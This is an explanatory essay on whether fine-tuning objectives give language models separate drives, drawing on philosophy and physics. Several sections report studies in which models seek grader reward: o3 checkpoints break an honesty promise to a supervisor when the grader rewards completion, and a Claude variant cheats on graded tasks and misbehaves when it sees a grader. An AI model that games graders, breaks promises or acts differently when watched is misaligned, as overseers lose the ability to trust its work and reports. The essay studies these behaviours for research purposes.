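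Højmark and colleagues found that their documents had to describe two parties in conflict. In earlier attempts, when the documents described only one party, models assumed that the others agreed with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law required Python comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would endorse the law and started writing comprehensions. To validate the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each version.

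They measure reward-seeking as the difference in log odds between the two copies:

gap = logit R(grader prefers the feature) − logit R(grader prefers the alternative)

R is the share of answers with the feature, and logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed little, so the models had not just become generally more responsive to the documents.

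In a more serious test, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described a grader that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. In log odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. Explicit remarks about graders would have been a poor guide to this change, because both checkpoints made them in 30% to 32% of transcripts in the researchers' reward-seeking evaluations.

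This is similar to the reward half of a transfer test. The researchers changed what the model had learned about reward without giving it any reward, and its behaviour changed accordingly. But training on about 20 million tokens of documents had also given the copies different weights, and the documents' general emphasis on honesty may have affected both copies. At the early checkpoint, both broke the promise less often than the model had before training on any documents.

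The model learned new information about a grader's preferences by predicting text, as in pretraining, while r again stayed the same. The grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, but neither corresponds to the reference model. A KL penalty applies to any departure from π0, regardless of who would like the result.

Some evidence points to a grader representation inside a network. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which probes found different internal states in environments that were easier and harder to cheat in, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the internal state against the direction that represents the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Because people can find and alter such a representation, it is a better candidate for a run-time process than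 a log-probability difference. Supporting the fifth claim would still require a second part that supplies the reference model's logits.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a pseudonymous researcher, vigji (2026), tried to replicate the reward-seeking result in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with a checker, and failed. This was a course project on one model, and the method might have missed reward-seeking that was there, but the result counts against the idea that a reward term alone produces a process aimed at the grader.

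### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The range of training tasks might determine whether a model learns to seek reward, if the presence of a reward term doesn't. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model in which reasoning about reward competes with behaviours that earn high reward without reasoning about it. In this model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still win if the tasks are diverse enough, though the rarer it is at the start, the more diverse they must be.

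Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. About 10 updates reinforce a habit that helps with only one kind, while all 1,000 reinforce a strategy that helps with every kind. If there is only one kind of task, all 1,000 updates reinforce both, and the habit keeps any advantage it started with.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and coauthors from several organisations, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and the measurements are meant to let researchers compare and test them.

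Both accounts are about how frequent a behaviour becomes. A network could produce reward-seeking behaviour with a distinct representation of the grader or with many overlapping habits, and we could not tell which from the frequencies.

### Comparing the parts with the terms

Researchers found the competition and the candidate parts described above by examining networks or their behaviour. Set against π0 and r, the parts line up badly:

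| Model | What researchers found | Relation to π0 and r |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium after DPO | Toxic vectors and a shift that keeps them less active | The vectors are a fragment of π0; the shift does not isolate r |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A default "can't answer" reply and features that suppress it | One reward could favour both |
| Qwen-2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | Neurons that help to predict success | A forecast about r at most; no counterpart to π0 |
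| Qwen2.5-0.5B trained with hints | Copying the hint and doing the sum | Both can earn r; neither represents π0 |
| o3 checkpoints | Sensitivity to the grader's preferences over other parties' | The grader is related to r; no counterpart to π0 |

So far, the evidence for competing parts is for parts other than the two in the fifth claim. This does not rule out a network that contains those two. Most of these researchers were looking for something else, and researchers using interchange interventions with suitable controls could still find reference logits and a reward effect in some model.

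Competition can also depend heavily on the situation. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated inventively on graded tasks. On alignment tests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave in such cases too by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

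Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with a common story in which two kinds of training conflict. Training on conversations makes a model better behaved, training on automatically graded tasks makes it worse behaved, and the finished model is somewhere in between. Both influences in that story come from fine-tuning, so a popular account of two competing influences need not include pretraining as one of them. The experiment also fits poorly with the idea that the two influences are constantly in conflict, because the model behaved in one way or the other depending on whether the task looked graded.

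Some researchers who explain behaviour by its history explicitly avoid claims about mechanisms. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described one such account, the behavioral selection model, on its blog. It predicts which patterns of thought a model will end up with from how likely each pattern was to begin with and how far it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Redwood Research compares this to Bayesian updating, and it closely resembles the product of π0 and exp(r/β). The blog post treats a model's motivations only as a way of predicting its outputs from its inputs, and does not claim that the network contains mechanisms shaped like motivations or beliefs.

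## What it takes to attribute two drives to one network

A drive may not have to be a mechanism, since Redwood Research can discuss a model's motivations without claiming that the network contains matching mechanisms. This matters for the sixth claim in the argument from two terms to two pulls, that each of the two quantities is a drive. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes something a desire or a drive, mostly with people and animals in mind. Some look for a part of the system that causes the behaviour, some for a pattern in the behaviour, and some for a history that gave a part its purpose.

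### A part for each drive

On a mechanistic account, a drive is an internal state that helps cause what a system does. Suppose someone who is thirsty and lonely walks to the kitchen, where there is water and a friend. If only thirst caused the walk, only thirst explains it. This explanation makes sense only if thirst and loneliness are separate enough for one to cause behavior without the other.

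Some researchers search a language model for internal representations that could constitute its beliefs, desires and intentions. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* calls this approach representationalist and criticizes it.

Whether neural networks have such states is an old dispute. As Tsvetkov recounts, the philosopher Paul Churchland and, separately, William Ramsey and colleagues argued around 1990 that beliefs and desires do not correspond neatly to a network's computational states. Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon trained a small network to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. The same connections stored all 16 answers, so they saw no sense in asking which stored belief had produced a given answer. Their argument is weaker now, because interchange interventions can sometimes isolate a quantity that a network has spread over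 many neurons. But it still shows that a mechanistic account must distinguish the two drives within the network's computation, because there are no separate drives to count if the same connections do everything at once.

A separable part isn't enough to establish a drive either. Changing a thermostat's temperature reading affects only what the heating does next, while changing its setting changes the temperature it works towards. The setting is therefore more like a drive, and the reading more like a belief. A representation of what the grader prefers is likewise like the reading. A drive to please the grader would also need something in the network that makes the model act on that representation.

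The reference model's influence is harder to describe this way. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) runs the reference model alongside the fine-tuned one, but nothing in the system measures or corrects how far the answer departs from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues' controller did something like this when it raised β after the model had drifted too far, but it was part of the training program. So on a strict mechanistic account, even a network that computed the reference logits internally might default to its pretrained behaviour without having a drive towards it.

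### A pattern in the behaviour

Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of the interpretationist view, held that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain and predict its behaviour. He described a chess program's designer who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful to anyone playing against the rival program, although no line of that program's code contained such a rule. The tendency came from many other features working together.

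In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) draw on Dennett and Donald Davidson to apply this view to language models. On the version they describe, a system has beliefs and desires if its overall behaviour shows the right patterns, even if no particular internal states correspond to them. They stress that very simple creatures could therefore have beliefs and desires, and that the view requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

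An interpretationist could therefore attribute two drives to a network with no separable parts if two drives explained its behaviour better than one. Suppose an assistant shortens its answers when it learns that the grader likes short ones, but resists more when brevity would require unusual phrasing. One could explain this by a desire to please the grader and a reluctance to write unusual text, or by a single desire to be clear, since unusual phrasing is often hard to follow. A researcher could test these explanations on cases where unusual phrasing is clearer. If the assistant still avoids it, that is some support for the explanation with two drives.

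Even good behavioural evidence may fit several pairs of drives. A person who leaves home without an umbrella may think rain unlikely or may not mind getting wet. The problem is worse for the KL-regularized objective, because a different reference distribution with a compensating reward gives exactly the same ideal optimum. Interpretationists can prefer the simplest pair, or the pair that makes the system look most reasonable, but they still may not pick π0 and r.

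A prior question is whether the behaviour is steady enough to explain by goals at all. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat a robust disposition to act as a requirement separate from internal representations. They argue that language models meet key conditions for representation, but find the evidence about action inconclusive. If a model abandons an apparent goal whenever someone rewords the prompt, attributing that goal to it does little to help predict its behaviour.

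On this account, the loss can suggest which drives to test for, but it is not part of the evidence that the network has them. For example, someone who has read the training code may think sooner of testing for a desire for reward.

### What selection made a part for

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed accounts on which a thing's function depends directly on its history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because ancestors' hearts helped them survive by pumping, and that is why there are hearts today. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function. Millikan extends the idea to desires, whose function is to help bring about what is desired.

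Nicholas Shea's version also counts learning from feedback as a process that can give a part its function, so the account can apply to trained networks. Philosophers call accounts of this kind teleosemantic. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models satisfy the key conditions of these accounts, among others.

Of the three approaches, this one best supports a link between the terms of an objective and drives. A network might have two separable parts. One part checks the arithmetic in an answer, and the reward strengthened it because checked answers scored higher. The other part keeps sentences grammatical. The reward model has a flaw that favours strings of repeated words, so at each update the reward lowers a weight in the grammar part by 0.02 while the penalty raises it by 0.02. Without the penalty, a weight of 1 would have reached zero after 50 updates. The penalty preserved the grammar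 part because that part keeps the model's answers close to the reference model's. On a selection account, one could reasonably say that the two parts have different functions, each due to a different term.

This argument also holds when the objective is rewritten, because it depends on what would have happened during training with a different reward model or without the penalty.

However, the number of functions need not match the number of terms in the fine-tuning objective. In the runs that put the K1 estimate in the loss, the penalty exerted no pull on average, so nothing in those models could have survived because of a steady pull from it. Many grammatical abilities also survive in models trained with β at zero. Pretraining selected these abilities for predicting text before there was any penalty, so under a selection account they can have a function that doesn't depend on the fine-tuning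 objective.

It can also be unclear which effect of a part counts as its function. Frogs snap at flies but also at other small dark moving things, and philosophers have long argued about whether the frog's detector is for finding flies, food or small dark things. Selection favoured all three together in the ponds where frogs evolved. Similarly, a part that checks arithmetic produces correct answers, high scores and satisfied graders, and the history of training may not show which of these is its function.

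Some philosophers would question whether gradient descent selects anything, since it adjusts one network instead of choosing among many. The comparison with selection works better for reinforcement learning, which samples several answers and makes the better ones more likely, although it selects among answers rather than parts of the network. An account of what parts are for also requires the network to have parts, and a function alone doesn't make a part a desire. The grammar part has a function, but so does a heart, which doesn't desire to pump. On Millikan's view, a desire also has to represent the outcome that it helps to bring about.

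### Three networks

The differences between the accounts are easiest to see with three networks that behave alike. Developers train Network A with a reward and a KL penalty. They then train Network B to reproduce A's answers, without a reward model or a reference model, and B matches A on every prompt that anyone tries. Network C comes from a faulty machine that fills a file with random bits, which happen to match A's weights exactly, though this is extremely unlikely.

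On a mechanistic account, either A and C both have two drives or neither does, because the same weights carry out the same arithmetic. Which is true depends on what researchers find inside them. B has to be investigated separately because, like Meng and colleagues' student network, it might reproduce its teacher's parts or produce the same output another way.

Interpretationists who care only about behaviour attribute the same drives to all three, whatever those drives are. This holds only if B would also match A on prompts nobody has tried. Real imitators can fall slightly short of this, as Chen and colleagues' student models did. A difference that appears only in unusual situations could still justify attributing different drives.

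On a selection account, A, B and C differ in the functions of their parts. If A has suitable parts, the reward and the penalty may have given them functions. B's parts are there because they helped to match A's answers, so even a part that looks exactly like one of A's would have a different history and probably a different function. In Millikan's theory, however, copies can inherit a function from an original, and B's answers count as copies of A's because different answers from A would have led to different answers from B. One could argue that B's answers inherit a function from A's, but B's internal parts were never copied from anything. C has no history of selection, so none of its parts has a function.

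| Account | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Two drives only if it has two parts with the right roles | Open until someone examines it | Same as A |
| Interpretationist | Two drives if they best explain its behaviour | Same as A, if the match extends to new prompts | Same as A |
| Selection history | Two drives only if suitable parts owe their functions to the two terms | Functions come from matching A | No functions, so no drives |

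Network C resembles Swampman, from a thought experiment Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks out of the swamp, appears to recognize Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson argued that it doesn't recognize the friends, because it has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by its words, because it never learned them in settings that would give them meaning.

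Millikan's theory implies that Swampman has no beliefs or desires at first, and Millikan accepts this. Many people find it hard to accept, and Swampman is a standard objection to the theory. On Shea's account, Swampman would begin to acquire functions as it learned from the effects of its behaviour. Network C couldn't do this while its weights stayed fixed, but it could if a company began to train it.

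Interpretationists do not have to agree about C. Davidson held that interpreting a speaker involves the causal history that connects words with things, so a follower of Davidson could attribute beliefs and desires to A but not to C. A follower of Dennett would see little point in that distinction, since the same attributions predict both networks' behavior equally well.

History does not help predict the next answer once someone has the exact weights and can run them. Defenders of the historical account can reply that talk about drives has other uses. If a part of A developed because it gave users accurate information and it now flatters them, we can say that it is malfunctioning, which we could not say of the same part in C. This helps people describe what went wrong in training, but it depends on the history of particular parts. Two terms in A's objective would not by themselves give A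 two drives on any of the three accounts.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alignment researchers have a related dispute about the reward term alone. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward does not become a network's goal just because it shapes what the network computes. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. It need not represent reward explicitly, so an interpretationist could apply the definition without examining the agent's internals.

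In Turner's main example, a person trains an AI to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press updates the network to make whatever led to the tidying more likely. The network is probably processing information about trash at that moment, so the update strengthens computations about trash. Later, the AI learns that the button causes these updates. Turner sees no clear reason for it to want to press the button, because its past training has strengthened tidying, not any plan to obtain button presses. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes it seem obvious that an agent would want it.

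Turner argues that training can select for agents that get high reward without producing agents that try to maximize it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people do not generally try to maximize that. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is equally selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. This is the same problem as in the frog example, and it limits what we can conclude from the reward term using a selection account.

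Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably reach the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume conditions that real agents don't meet, so they don't show that a real agent's policy gets the most reward. Turner points out, for example, that an agent that tried every possible action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

In 2025, Turner withdrew one of the arguments, which held that reward could become a primary goal only if thoughts about it arose early in training, before an agent would know what reward was. A language model already has the concept from pretraining, so fine-tuning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. Turner also distinguishes reward optimization from specification gaming, where a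 model finds an unintended way to satisfy the stated task, for example by writing the expected test results into a program.

Højmark and colleagues found that o3 is sensitive to graders. A model that adjusts its work to what it believes a grader rewards is doing more than exploiting a loophole, but it may never interfere with the reward signal or prefer that signal to finishing the task.

Critics reply that a simple training rule can produce a system that does optimize reward. In a game with two levers, the good lever pays 80% of the time and the other pays 20%. A small network with no input learns to pull the left lever because it is the good one during training. If the levers then swap and the weights stay fixed, the network keeps pulling left, so it does not pursue reward even though reward shaped it.

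A different network, trained by the same rule, receives its past choices and payments as input and plays a game where the levers have a 5% chance of swapping after each turn. The best strategy is to keep track of which lever is probably good. If the left lever is good with probability 0.95 and the player pulls it without success, the probability falls to about 0.79 by Bayes' rule, allowing for another swap. After a second failure it falls to about 0.49, so the player should switch to the right lever. A network that has learned this strategy will switch levers while its weights stay fixed. It behaves as if it had beliefs about the levers and made plans, although the rule that trained it includes neither.

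This example shows that we can't generally infer from a simple training rule that the trained system cannot pursue reward. It doesn't refute Turner's prediction, because Turner's definition applies only where task and reward can differ, and in the lever game getting the reward is the whole task. A network could also behave the same way without calculating probabilities. From this starting point, "switch after two failures in a row" gives the same choice as Bayes' rule, and a network could store that habit using less capacity. On a mechanistic account, a network that updates probabilities differs from one that counts failures. An interpretationist would want a test where the two choose differently, such as a game with a much higher chance of swaps.

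Both sides need evidence about the trained system, Turner to rule out reward optimizers and the critics to establish one. Neither a description of policy gradients nor the presence of reward in the objective is enough. The network with no input and the one with a memory had the same training rule and both earned reward, but they learned in different settings and behaved differently after the levers swapped.

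### Pulls as component forces

People who speak of two pulls can also defend the idea by analogy with physics. A book on a table does not move, yet physicists say that gravity pulls it down and the table pushes it up. They can say this without dividing the book into a part that falls and a part that rises. Perhaps reward and pretraining pull on a model's answers in the same way, and only their combined effect is visible. Massin notes in *The Composition of Forces* that earlier writers borrowed the addition of forces as a model for how desires and motives combine.

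Philosophers of physics disagree, though, about whether component forces are real. Cartwright, in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, discusses two bodies that have both mass and electric charge. The law of gravitation gives one force between them and Coulomb's law gives another. According to Cartwright, neither of these forces occurs, only their resultant. She writes that "Nature does not 'add' forces" and holds that the addition happens in our calculations.

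Cartwright's stronger example is the carbon atom, whose ground state has five energy levels. Physicists explain them in stages. A rough approximation gives a single level. A more exact treatment of the repulsion between electrons splits it into three, and the effect of the electrons' spin splits the lowest of those into three again. This explanation is good, but the lowest of the three intermediate levels is not among the atom's five, because it would exist only if the spin effect were absent. Describing a fine-tuned model as a reference model tilted by reward could be just as good an explanation, even if the reference model's logits occur nowhere in the fine-tuned model's forward pass.

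Others hold that the component forces are real. Lewis Creary proposed that gravity and electricity each produce a real force, that a further law gives the resulting motion, and that the resultant force is only mathematical. Cartwright conceded that Creary may be right about forces, but doubted that the approach works for causes in general. In most sciences, no rule like vector addition covers every combination of causes, and Cartwright wants experimental evidence before accepting new intermediate entities.

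Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, agrees with Cartwright that component forces aren't real but finds gaps in Cartwright's argument. Cartwright assumes that the resultant exists, and considers only one way in which components could be real, as parts of the resultant. Cartwright's objection to that view also concerns motions, not forces. A body that moves north-east makes no purely northward movement, but a northward force could still act on it. Wilson instead argues that if the components together are enough to accelerate a body, and the resultant is also enough, then every such acceleration has two complete causes. Wilson avoids this by giving up the components.

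Massin holds that component forces and their resultant both exist and are partly identical. If a force of 10 newtons pulls a cart east and another of 4 newtons pulls it west, the resultant is 6 newtons east. On Massin's view, the resultant is the part of the eastward force that nothing opposes. The other 4 newtons east and the 4 newtons west still put the cart under stress.

Dethier's *Forces in a true and physical sense* is the most useful contribution for the comparison with language models. Any sets of forces with the same sum predict the same motion for a single body. For the cart, 10 newtons east and 4 west predict the same motion as 100 east and 94 west. Dethier argues that we can still identify the real forces because each one belongs to a physical interaction, such as a collision or a gravitational attraction. Whatever pulls the cart east with 10 newtons is pulled west with 10 newtons,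 so different sets of forces have different effects on other bodies.

Astronomers used this constraint in the nineteenth century. Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers soon found Neptune. He also attributed irregularities in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, called Vulcan. Simon Newcomb objected in 1882 that any planet exerting the required force on Mercury would also disturb Venus in ways that conflicted with observation. The extra force fitted Mercury's motion, but no interaction produced it.

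Training meets Dethier's standard fairly well, because each contribution to an update has its own source, which an engineer can replace. Describing training as a contest between two pulls is therefore well justified, at least for people who accept component forces.

Splitting a deployed model's logits into two terms doesn't show that the network runs two processes, because a split that uses an unrelated network fits the output just as exactly. To choose between the splits, we would need evidence beyond this fit, such as the effects researchers look for with interchange interventions.

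A simple check is to remove one of the two influences and see what changes. If someone takes the table away, the book falls, because gravity was acting on it all along. Deleting the reference model after training changes none of the deployed model's answers, but with DeRa at λ = 0.5, it would remove half of the calculation behind the next token.
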